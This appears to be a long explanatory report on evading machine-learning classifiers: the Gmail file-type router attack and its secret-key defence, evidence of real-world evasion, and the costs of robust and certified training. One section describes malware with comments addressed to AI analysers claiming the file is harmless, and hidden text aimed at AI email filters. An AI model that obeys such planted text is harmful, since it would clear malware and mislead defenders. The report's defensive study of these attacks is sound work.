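This is a realistic possibility, partly because the researchers had picked a file that popular scanners missed. Bursztein reports that in 2019 Gmail's own scanners missed more than 25% of malicious Office documents. If the PDF scanner missed 25% of files like this one, Gmail would be at most four times as likely to deliver the file if the attack worked as if it had no effect. Google has improved its scanners since 2019, which would make the delivery stronger evidence that the attack worked, but the researchers' choice of file makes it weaker evidence.

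A single delivery is also weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed, since even an attack that works only 5% of the time can succeed on the first attempt. A better experiment would send each of many malicious PDFs twice, once with the perturbation and once without, and leave off the extension both times. The difference between the two delivery rates would show how much fooling the router helps malicious files get through.

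Google's engineers later changed the production model, which is some indirect evidence that the problem was real. They could presumably check which scanner had handled the file, so the change suggests they believed outsiders could misroute attachments, whether or not this particular PDF would have got through anyway.

### Keeping a different model in production

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to protect Gmail while keeping a version of Magika public. Gmail would use a private model, and they asked how well attacks would transfer to it. They assumed that the attacker knew how Google had trained the private model and could collect similar files, but didn't have its weights or other secrets. The attacker would train substitute models and look for changes that fooled all of them at once.

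The table shows what happened when the defender changed various things about the private or public model.

| Change | Attacker with one model to work from | Attacker with many substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with different random starting weights | 35% success with 10 bytes | Close to the success rate of a direct attack |
| Use a different architecture | Less success than with the same architecture | More success, but still not certain |
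| Read bytes from slightly different places in the file | Much less success | More than 90% success |
| Make the public model's gradients unlike the private model's | Less success | 90% success with far fewer changed bytes than with one model |

For the last of these, the developers adjust the public model to minimize

ordinary error + λ·cos(g, g'),

where g and g' are the gradients of the private and public models for the same file, and λ sets how much their similarity counts. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A change that helps against the public model should then do little against the private one. But an attacker who knows the procedure can apply it repeatedly to produce more models, and a change that fools enough of them tends to fool the private model too.

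These defences mostly raise the attacker's costs. Fratantonio and colleagues report that one training run for Magika took about a week. If each substitute took that long, training 512 would take about 86,000 hours of computing, or $86,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. Nasr and colleagues trained up to 4,096 substitutes for the defence that changes which bytes the model reads. That expense would put off most criminals, but even one additional substitute noticeably improved the attack against a retrained model, and an attacker can also compensate for having few substitutes by changing more bytes.

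Nasr and colleagues also used adversarial training, in which they trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Each model resisted attacks within its training limit, but the success rate of attacks beyond that limit approached 100%. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte limit and to below 90% with the 15-byte limit.

At 300 billion attachments a week, a fall of two percentage points in accuracy could mean 6 billion more misidentified files, although Gmail's mix of files differs from the test set's. An inaccurate router also helps attackers, because if it misidentifies more than one file in ten, some malware will reach the wrong scanner without any perturbation.

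### A secret key

The defence Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the private model. It uses part of AES, a standard encryption method that divides data into 16-byte blocks and mixes each block over at least ten rounds, using a secret key. Nasr and colleagues divide Magika's 1,536 input bytes into 96 blocks, apply only one round to each, and train the private model on the scrambled bytes.

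Full encryption would make the model useless, because changing one bit of a block would change the whole block unpredictably. In standard AES, one round spreads a change in one byte to four bytes of its block, and a second round spreads it to all 16. In the experiments, accuracy fell as the number of rounds increased.

With a fixed key, the same block always produces the same scrambled block. The bytes that mark the start of a certain file type are therefore scrambled the same way each time, and the model can learn to recognize the result. This is probably why accuracy fell much more under a version of the method in which each scrambled block also depends on the one before it.

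An attacker can train substitutes with other keys, but each learns different patterns, so changes that fool them are less likely to fool the private model. To test this, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitutes, each trained with a different key. The attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

This defence relies on secrecy, which security researchers often distrust. A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues distinguished defences that withstand attackers who can only send queries from defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. The simulated attacker here knew the method and lacked only the key, the same assumption used in ordinary encryption. However, the defence's own designers ran the test.

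Nasr and colleagues also list some ways around it. Someone who obtains the key and the private weights can run a white-box attack as before. Enough queries could also work, but each would mean emailing malware through Gmail and checking whether it arrived, which would probably draw attention to the account. Altering many bytes at random can still fool the model, even without any knowledge of it.

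That last weakness matters because attackers have so many bytes to work with. The 50-byte result shows that the public model is no longer much help to an attacker looking for small changes, but it is weaker evidence about large, crude ones.

### What each side can claim

People who think deployed classifiers are exposed can point to Gmail, one of the world's largest email services, which used a model that anyone could have studied in private. The attack on it was a perturbation attack in the strict sense, the altered files kept working, and criminals have an obvious reason to want malware delivered. Few Gmail users would have known that a neural network chose the scanner for their attachments. Google's developers knew of the risk but used the model because it identified ordinary files better than the older tools did, so other companies could easily make the same choice.

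Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. The evidence that this also gets malware through Gmail is one PDF tested without a control, which is too little to support a 90% success rate against the whole system.

Sceptics can point out that the researchers started with a PDF that popular scanners already missed. A criminal who has such a file could send it under its normal name, which would make victims more likely to open it. The perturbation would be worth the trouble only if Gmail's PDF scanner catches files that other scanners miss, and the paper doesn't measure how often it does. Gmail's extension rules also limited the attack before anyone changed the model, and Google then dealt with the attack without having to make the model robust in general.

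The Gmail case gives less support to the claim that attackers have easier methods than perturbation attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that this is a real setting in which an attacker should use a perturbation attack instead of a simpler trick. Their argument is plausible, but it is unproven because they don't compare how much effort or money each would take.

Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a newer version of the public model that recognizes more than 200 file types. Google says that the tool was being downloaded over a million times a month and that it still routes files in Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. Nasr and colleagues tested an older version, so their byte counts may not apply to the new one. But any organization that routes files with an unmodified public release is in the same position as Gmail before the fix, because an attacker can study the exact model in private.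 To get the same protection as Gmail, it would have to train its own model with a secret key. Nasr and colleagues said they would release the code for this, but not their training data, which is proprietary.

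## What attackers have been seen to do

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems, for crimes committed with computed perturbations, which are changes found by an algorithm instead of by hand. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still relied on this search, citing Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no concrete evidence shows a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. The paper repeats the older finding and does not add a new search. The database also contains only what somebody noticed and reported.

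Anonymous surveys can pick up incidents that never reach the news. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that evasion and poisoning occur in practice, though less often than ordinary security incidents. But the question was whether participants had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems, so someone who got past face recognition by wearing a wig would count. Only 28.7% of participants said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and many of the others probably couldn't have recognized a computed perturbation.

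### Phishing pages near the decision boundary

Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a well-known security company for data from its phishing detector. The detector used deep learning to recognize phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website so that visitors will type in their passwords. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages fell so close to the decision boundary that the detector was uncertain about them, and the company's experts had to review them by hand.

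The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 of the pages for signs of deliberate evasion. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of a MITRE ATLAS entry, lists the tricks they found.

| Trick | Count |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
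| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised login form | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts total 147, so some pages must have combined several tricks. Anyone with an image editor could make most of these changes in minutes. Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques have been known for decades.

Sources disagree about whether the tricks worked. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues call the detector "uncertain" about the 9,000 pages, while *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the 100 examples, says all 9,000 evaded it. According to PromptRiskDB, the pages evaded the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the system caught them.

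The sample also can't rule out computed attacks on this detector, because it contains only cases the detector was uncertain about. A page changed just enough to flip the detector's answer would be close to the decision boundary and could be among the 9,000. But if the attacker kept changing the page until the detector was confident that it was harmless, it would never appear in the sample. Carlini and Wagner's method lets the attacker do this by raising a single number, k.

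*Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022) looked at how phishing pages had bypassed detectors, using 13,000 pages that imitated brands such as Facebook and PayPal. It found five causes:

- The phishers hid their web addresses behind legitimate services, such as Google's website builder.
- The code of the phishing pages was structured much like that of harmless ones.
- Scripts produced the phishing content only in the visitor's browser.
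- The pages asked for something other than the usual passwords and card numbers, such as identity documents.
- The phishing content stayed hidden until a person interacted with the page.

None of these requires access to the detector. In the last case, the model may even classify the page correctly, because the page is harmless until somebody clicks.

### A contest that rewarded few queries

Unlike criminals, contestants in security competitions often publish their methods. In the 2021 anti-phishing challenge of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their expertise in phishing.

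SimBA and the Square Attack were designed to use few queries, so the contest suited algorithms like them. The result shows that skilled people could win without an algorithm, but not that an algorithm would have needed more queries.

A criminal might prefer the third team's approach, because that team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. The 288 extra queries would cost about 70 cents at Clarifai's 2018 price, far less than even an hour's work is worth. The tradeoff changes if the attacker can lose an account with each failed query.

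Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) report in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* that they came third in the following year's competition, with 46 of a possible 80 points. They used a strategy they call "benign overlap". Judging by its name, it seems similar to the Cylance bypass, in which researchers added text from a harmless program to malware.

### Altered images on Chinese social media

The closest thing to perturbation attacks that researchers have found in large numbers comes from illegal advertising. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected 4,042,698 images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, between March and August 2018. They were looking for pornographic pictures that advertisers had altered to get past automatic filters. Their software worked as follows:

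1. It kept only images with text or a QR code, since an advertisement has to tell people where to go.
2. It found the people in each image and cut out the regions around them.
3. It classified each region separately. Advertisers have to leave something for viewers to see, so some part of the picture is usually less disguised than the rest.
4. It ran the images it judged pornographic through detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one detector missed.

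This produced 4,353 images, or about one in 930. The table shows how advertisers had altered them. Many images appear in more than one row, and 816 combined at least three techniques.

| Technique | Share of altered images |
|---|---|
| Adding noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotating | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changing colours | 3.7% |
| Adding a texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% |
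| Making the picture semi-transparent | 1.0% |

All four detectors missed 35.6% of the images. That figure overstates how effective the alterations were, because the software had already discarded every image that all four detectors caught.

The most common technique was adding noise. Unlike the noise in a typical perturbation attack, it was clearly visible to people, and the advertisers had little reason to compute it. When Yuan and colleagues added random noise to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures, even a low level made Google's and Yahoo's detectors less likely to recognize them. Stronger noise had little further effect.

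Random noise of one brightness level barely moved the linear score in the earlier arithmetic, but noise that anyone can see destroys the edges and textures that a detector relies on. An advertiser whose viewers will tolerate a grainy picture doesn't need to keep the noise faint.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for computed perturbations directly, by searching the altered images for any that looked almost untouched but still got past all four detectors. They found none. To check that their software could detect such images, they used Carlini and Wagner's method to compute 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model. The model missed all 200, but the software flagged 196. They concluded that the advertisers were probably using a fixed set of tricks, not gradients.

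This is better evidence than an empty database search because it comes from images that were actually online and had evaded at least one detector. However, the search counted only images that passed all four detectors, and a perturbation computed against Baidu's filter might not have fooled Google's. The paper doesn't report whether the 200 test images got past the other three detectors. If they didn't, the search would not have counted them.

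How the advertisers worked helps explain why they didn't need better methods. In the largest campaign, 1,314 accounts posted 1,325 images in three months, and 1,238 of these were variants of the same picture. An advertiser who posts that many variants doesn't have to know which one will get through. This remained workable despite account bans. By the end of August, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted altered images, but some of the accounts were stolen, so part of the loss fell on their real owners.

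Strict moderation may be why advertisers alter images at all. A smaller search on Twitter found 6 altered images among 80,000, or about one in 13,000. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to China's censorship of explicit content. This fits the sceptics' prediction that attackers turn to evasion once they run out of easier options, although these advertisers used a crude form of it.

### Exercises and crimes in MITRE ATLAS

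ATLAS, the catalogue that contains the phishing study, is the best-known collection of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs it with help from banks, technology companies and security firms. Many of the entries are exercises by researchers or by a company's own staff, although EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, counts 57 "real-world case studies" in it.

The table sorts six cases that involve evading a classifier.

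| Case | Who did it | What they changed | Computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure service | Microsoft's red team | Inputs optimized with the target model and its data | Yes |
| Detector of malware traffic | Security researchers | Removed header fields that malware rarely uses | No |
| Cylance antivirus | Security researchers | Added harmless strings to malware | No |
| Proofpoint email filter | Security researchers | Wrote emails guided by a copied scoring model | Partly |
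| Face check in China | Criminals | Used stolen photographs and deepfakes | No |
| Phishing detector | Criminals | Altered logos and company names by hand | No |

The Azure case is a full white-box perturbation attack. According to PromptRiskDB, the team prepared adversarial examples offline, tested them through an exposed interface, and replayed them against the production system. The attack succeeded, but the attackers had the model and the data because they worked for the company.

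The researchers who attacked the traffic detector needed none of this. PromptRiskDB reports that they deleted parts of the packet headers, and the model then classified the packets as benign with more than 80% confidence. A criminal could do the same by trial and error.

In these six cases, everyone who computed an attack was testing a system, and none of the thefts involved such computation. The cases are too few to establish a rule, and they aren't a random sample. MITRE is also drawing such distinctions more carefully in its ATLAS catalogue, which now has a filter separating emerging techniques from mature ones and is updated monthly (MITRE, 2026).

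### Text aimed at language models

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware authors have started adding ordinary sentences to their files to influence any AI system that reads them. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes four families of such malware, with 84 samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026.

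The earliest example is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment, addressed to AI systems, saying that the script is harmless and not worth analysing. The computer ignores comments when it runs a script, so the comment doesn't affect how the malware works. But when an analyst asks a language model about the script, the model receives the comment too and may treat it as an instruction.

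The attackers wrote plain text and computed no perturbation, so they didn't need gradients, scores or a substitute model. If the language model's job is to label files as malicious or benign, the comment comes close to being a perturbation attack, but it works only on models that follow instructions.

The method is easy to use but unreliable. In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. Because the text has to be readable, defenders can always search for it. Even so, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four people or groups. They had evidently copied it, which takes no skill.

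Phishers attack email filters in a similar way, on a much larger scale. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) summarizes findings by the security company Barracuda, which found more than a million phishing emails containing harmless text that the recipient can't see. The hidden text makes a message look more like ordinary mail to a filter. Criminals are therefore using evasion attacks on deployed classifiers, but nothing in the summary suggests that anyone computed which words to add.

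### What a lack of cases shows

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found something that was there. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals use computed perturbations. If the AI Incident Database had a 10% chance of recording such a crime, finding none there should lower that estimate only to 47%. If the database had a 90% chance of recording one, the estimate should fall to 9%.

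The real chance is probably closer to the lower figure. A victim has to notice that a classifier was wrong, suspect an attack, work out how the attacker made the input, and tell somebody. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organizations, found that most weren't prepared for even the first steps and that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models.

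Reporting is also patchy. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but *Position* (2024), a proposal for describing AI security incidents, notes that there was no agreed template for security incidents and that experts hadn't settled what a report should contain. Existing records often omit relevant details. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 18 attacks in the AI Incident Database that used techniques listed in ATLAS or its sister catalogue for ordinary cyberattacks. The record for the example it discusses, an app used for political manipulation in India, doesn't include what the attackers knew about the models they faced.

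Some methods are also much easier to recognize than others. Talos could count its samples because each contains a readable message to an AI system. Faint noise in a picture, or 13 altered bytes in a PDF, is not an obvious sign of an attack. Known cases will therefore overrepresent crude attacks, even if criminals also use subtle ones.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their poster, they call the question of whether attackers use gradients a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for an impossible demand for proof, and they call for more research on the forensics of adversarial examples. Query attacks should leave traces in a company's logs, but a picture that the attacker prepares on a public model and submits once would not.

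The evidence is therefore strongest about what attackers commonly do. Researchers who look at large numbers of real evasions, such as the phishing pages and the altered images, find simple tricks. If computed perturbations were common there, researchers should have found some. But they could easily have missed a few skilled attackers who use such perturbations rarely, against valuable targets.

### Whether AI lowers the cost

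If Berlin of Sophos is right that the engineering takes more work than computing the perturbation, AI agents that write and test software could do much of that engineering for someone with little expertise.

Language models also make alternatives to perturbation attacks easier to carry out. Hiding text in emails is an old trick, but in the phishing emails that Barracuda found, attackers used language models to produce the hidden text at scale, according to the OECD summary.

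Cheaper labour could still change which method an attacker chooses. Suppose that a perturbation attack takes 40 hours of work and $24 in queries, while a cruder method takes 4 hours, and that an hour costs $50. The perturbation costs $2,024 and the crude method $200. If AI cuts the hours for both by 90%, the costs fall to $224 and $20. The perturbation is still about ten times as expensive, but the difference has shrunk from $1,824 to $204. An attacker who expects to earn an extra $500 because the perturbation takes longer to detect would now choose it. (These numbers are invented, and AI may not help both methods equally.)

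AI can't provide everything an attacker needs. An agent could compute the clinic owner's noise even if the owner knew none of the mathematics, but it couldn't provide free test queries on the insurer's model or get the scan past a radiologist.

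## When robust training is worth its cost

Training a classifier to resist small changes to its inputs costs a company more than standard training, and the finished model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If few attackers compute perturbations, those extra mistakes can easily cost the company more than the attacks would have.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss even after an attacker has made the most damaging change the budget allows to every input. With θ for the weights, the developer wants

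min over θ of the average of [max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(θ, x + d, y)],

where the average runs over all training inputs x and their correct classes y. Finding the exact inner maximum for a large network is impractical, so the developer approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run an attack, usually projected gradient descent, to find a damaging change to each image.
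3. Keep those changes fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four ImageNet classifiers whose developers had used three attack steps in each round of training, which requires four gradient computations per round instead of the usual one. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. For example, the best robust model for CIFAR-10 learned from 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself.

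The attack in the second step finds a bad change but not always the worst one, so a model can resist the attack it was trained on and still fail against a better one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's listed score if someone finds a stronger attack. Stronger attacks lowered one defence's score from 71.28% to 64.20% and another's from 18.50% to 7.40%.

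### What robust models score

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model gets right after an attacker alters each one within the budget. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% with a budget of 8/255, and got 93.68% of unaltered images right. The undefended model on the same list had a robust accuracy of 0.0% and got 94.78% of unaltered images right.

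The robust model's accuracy on unaltered images is only 1.1 points lower than the undefended model's, but the robust model is also a much larger network. Among robust models with the same architecture as the undefended one, the most robust classifies 92.16% of unaltered images correctly, a loss of 2.6 points, and its robust accuracy is 67.73%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with undefended models, because papers on robustness rarely report what an undefended model would have scored. The last column of the table gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy relative to an undefended model of the same or a similar design.

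| Image collection | Top robust model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Best undefended model, unaltered images | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The robust CIFAR-100 scores also come from RobustBench. The robust ImageNet scores are for AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues trained on a web-scale collection of images (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024). *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a slightly higher robust accuracy of 71.54%.

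The averages are only a rough guide to how much accuracy a new model would lose. About half of Bunzel's comparisons use an undefended model with a related design because nobody had published a score for one with the same design. With exact matches only, the average drop on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. The ImageNet average also leaves out AdvXL, which comes closer to the best undefended model than any of the 30 models Bunzel counted.

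Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images by combining an ordinary network with a robust one, though they then have to run both. One such combination on RobustBench classifies 95.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 69.71%. Both figures are higher than those of the listed undefended model.

These scores all apply to one kind of change. AdvXL's robust accuracy is about 70% when the budget limits either the largest change to a pixel value or the Euclidean length, but 46.7% when it limits the sum of all the changes. An attacker who ignores the budget can make a wider range of changes, and resisting small changes evidently doesn't make a model classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images designed to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree, and showed them to 60 people. On these images, 17 other robust models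 agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Guarantees within a radius

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change smaller than a stated radius can alter the classifier's answer for a particular input. Unlike a leaderboard score, the proof also covers attacks within that radius that nobody has invented yet.

The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier:

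1. Make many copies of the input and add different random noise to each.
2. Classify all the copies and return the most common class.
3. Compute the radius from how clearly that class won.

Two images that differ only slightly produce almost the same collection of noisy copies, so a small change can't shift the vote by much. If a share q of all possible noisy copies belongs to the winning class, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

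R = σ·Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a share of 61% gives a radius of 0.14, and a share of 90% gives 0.64. More noise increases σ but also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers q.

The classifier has to run many times to estimate q reliably. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) used 2,000 runs per ImageNet image. At that rate, a service that receives a million images a day would need two billion runs a day. At a radius of 0.14, the paper certified the answers for 70% of images, and the answers for 56% of all images were both certified and correct.

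A smoothed classifier usually abstains when it can't certify its answer. If the insurer smoothed its X-ray classifier and got the same results, someone, presumably a radiologist, would have to assess 300 of every 1,000 scans.

A radius of 0.14 is also tiny. The attack in the earlier linear example changed each of 150,528 values by one brightness level, and that change has a Euclidean length of 1.52, almost eleven times the certified radius. A certificate of this size therefore doesn't cover even the faintest whole-image change that an ordinary image file can record. The model may still resist such a change, because a certificate gives only a lower bound on robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found certified accuracy up to 30 points below measured robustness, although part of that gap exists because the measured figure excludes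 inputs the model misclassified even without an attack.

Researchers are finding ways to certify robustness with less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the certification step to a single run of the classifier, or 51 runs including those that choose the label, by accepting a weaker guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs would both pass certification and have an answer that an attacker had flipped.

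That guarantee assumes that the images, before any attack, resemble a random sample of the service's usual inputs. A fraudster who can choose which image to alter may pick one that is unusually easy to attack, and the 5% limit then no longer applies. The original form of smoothing doesn't have this problem because it certifies each image separately.

Another approach is to build the network so that its scores can't change quickly. If a score changes by at most K for each unit of distance, and the score is m away from the decision boundary, no change shorter than m/K can flip the answer. This guarantee is certain and takes only one run of the network, but the restriction makes networks harder to train. The best network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) had two billion parameters. It classified 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly and could certify 41.2% as correct at a radius of about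 0.14. With training for a radius of 1, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. The median undefended model in Bunzel's comparison gets 82.6% right, so few companies would accept this trade for large, varied images.

### The break-even rule

Whether adversarial training pays depends on how many errors it prevents, how many it adds, and what each kind costs. Raff and colleagues turned this into a simple model with these quantities:

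- A is the normal model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.
- z is the accuracy a company gives up by using the robust model.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- r is the cost of an error on an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error.

They assume that every attack fools the normal model. The robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If an ordinary error costs 1, the average cost per input is

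(1 − p)(1 − A) + rp for the normal model, and

(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + rp(1 − A + z) for the robust model.

Setting the two equal and cancelling what they share leaves (1 − p)z = rp(A − z). The left side is the cost of the extra ordinary errors, and the right side is the saving on attacks. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = rpA/(1 − p + rp).

Suppose the normal model is 95% accurate, the robust one is 90% accurate, and 100 of every 10,000 inputs are attacks. The normal model makes 495 ordinary errors and misclassifies all 100 attacks. The robust model makes 990 ordinary errors and misclassifies 10 attacks. The robust model therefore prevents 90 attack errors but adds 495 ordinary ones, which is worthwhile only if an attack error costs the company more than 5.5 times as much as an ordinary one.

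The table gives the break-even loss, in percentage points, for a normal model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

In Raff and colleagues' example of the rule, where p is 1% and r is 1, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. They recommend against robust models for most companies, but they also call equal costs (r = 1) unrealistic. When a bank wrongly approves an ordinary loan, the borrower may return the money or a court may order repayment. If the borrower is a fraudster, the money may already be in a country that won't cooperate, and they say the costs could then differ by orders of magnitude.

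With r = 10 and 1% attacks, a company could accept a loss of up to 8.7 points of accuracy, about the average loss on ImageNet. The same averages can therefore support opposite decisions depending on r and p, which companies rarely measure. Yuan and colleagues' counts of altered pornographic images, about one in 930 on two Chinese platforms and one in 13,000 on Twitter, give a rough idea of p on social media. For a robust model that is 7.6 points less accurate to be worthwhile, r would have to exceed about 80 on the Chinese platforms and 1,100 on Twitter. Even then the model might not help, because most of the advertisers used visible changes far larger than a typical training budget.

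Training costs make robust training harder to justify. With a 5-point loss, 1% attacks and r = 10, the robust model saves about 4 cents per input if an ordinary error costs $1. If the normal model costs $10,000 to train and the robust one costs 100 times as much, the company breaks even after about 24 million inputs. A company that retrains every quarter needs that many inputs each quarter to break even.

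### Testing the assumptions

The break-even rule makes a robust model look better than it is, because both of its assumptions about success rates favour it. Let u be the share of attacks that get a wrong answer from the normal model, and v the share that get one from the robust model. The robust model is then cheaper if

rp(u − v) > (1 − p)z.

The table shows how large r has to be to justify a 5-point loss when 1% of inputs are attacks.

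| Situation | u | v | r has to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff and colleagues' assumptions | 100% | 10% | 5.5 |
| The robust model does as well as the best one on CIFAR-10 | 100% | 26% | 6.7 |
| Attackers know little about the normal model | 33% | 10% | 22 |
| Attackers make changes larger than the training budget | 100% | 90% | 50 |

The imperfect scores of current robust models hardly affect whether robust training is worthwhile. It matters much more whether attackers stay within the perturbation budget used in training. In the Gmail study, adversarially trained models failed almost every time attackers exceeded that budget.

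The rule also assumes that p is fixed, but attackers respond to defences. If one fraudster finds a change that works on the normal model and sells it, p may rise from 1% to 10%, which lowers the r needed to justify a 5-point loss from 5.5 to 0.5. A company that waits for attacks to become common before starting robust training may suffer losses for months.

Attackers may give up if the model is robust. The company would then see few attacks and might conclude that it had wasted its money, unless it compared them with the attacks it would have faced otherwise. But if the attackers only switch to stolen scans or forged documents, the company has paid for the robust model and still loses money to fraud.

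For query attacks, a company should count successful attacks rather than suspicious inputs. An attacker who sends 1,752 queries to produce one useful image adds 1,752 to a count of suspicious inputs but causes only one harmful error.

### Defences outside the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies can make an attack less likely more cheaply by changing the system around the model. They acknowledge that these measures create more friction for users and more work for staff.

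| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Entry barriers, such as a credit card or security key | Each new account costs money or leaves a trail | Sign-up takes longer, and some people lack what it requires |
| Hidden scores | Only label-only and transfer attacks remain | They can't see how uncertain an answer is |
| Added rules | Fooling the model is no longer enough | Unusual but honest requests fail |
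| Random audits | A repeated attack is likely to come to light | Some lose privacy, and some may wait longer |
| Frequent retraining | A change prepared earlier may stop working | The same input may get a different answer later |
| Human review | A person may notice what the model missed | Decisions take longer |

An attacker can't satisfy a good rule by altering the input a little more. For a service that recognizes customers by voice, Raff and colleagues suggest accepting calls only from phones that customers have registered. An attacker then can't use a perturbed recording from any other phone, but a customer who has just lost a registered phone can't access the service either.

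Companies can also look for customers who behave oddly. Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who appears to live in France but uses a translation service for many language pairs, none of which includes French. A translator with foreign clients might do the same, so Raff and colleagues recommend following up on such cases and using the level of risk to decide whether the response should be automatic. Detectors that look for runs of similar queries can also raise false alarms.

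Attackers can also exploit rules and reviews. In Microsoft's guidance on ranking reports of AI flaws, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) describe trolls who use certain words until the AI bans them, which shuts out legitimate users whose names contain those words. They also warn that attackers can cause so many false alarms that staff can't pick out the real ones. A company that sends every doubtful input to a person therefore needs a plan for days with ten times the usual number.

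Random audits are the most useful of these measures for deciding whether to build a robust model, because they help to measure p. The company picks inputs at random, has experts label them carefully, and investigates any that the model got wrong. If it checks 300 inputs and finds no successful attack, it can be 95% confident that such attacks make up less than 1% of inputs. Audits can also catch repeated attacks. If the company audits 1% of inputs and an attacker uses the same trick 100 times, there is a 63% chance that it checks at least one of those inputs.

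A model with 95% accuracy will get about 15 of the 300 audited inputs wrong without any attack, and the experts have to tell these errors apart from attacks. An audit also needs far more checks when attacks are rare but very damaging. If r is 1,000, robust training that lowers accuracy by 5 points is worthwhile once about one input in 18,000 is an attack, and ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 54,000 checks.

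Raff and colleagues describe quarterly retraining as a slow way to make attacks stop working, so a company that relies on it may want to retrain more often. Adversarial training makes that harder because it makes each round more expensive. Frequent retraining also won't stop an attacker who can study each new version.

Raff and colleagues recommend these measures from experience and case studies but did not measure their effects, so it is uncertain how much any of them would reduce attacks. Still, a company can usually try them one at a time and drop those that annoy customers, whereas an expensive model is harder to try out and drop.

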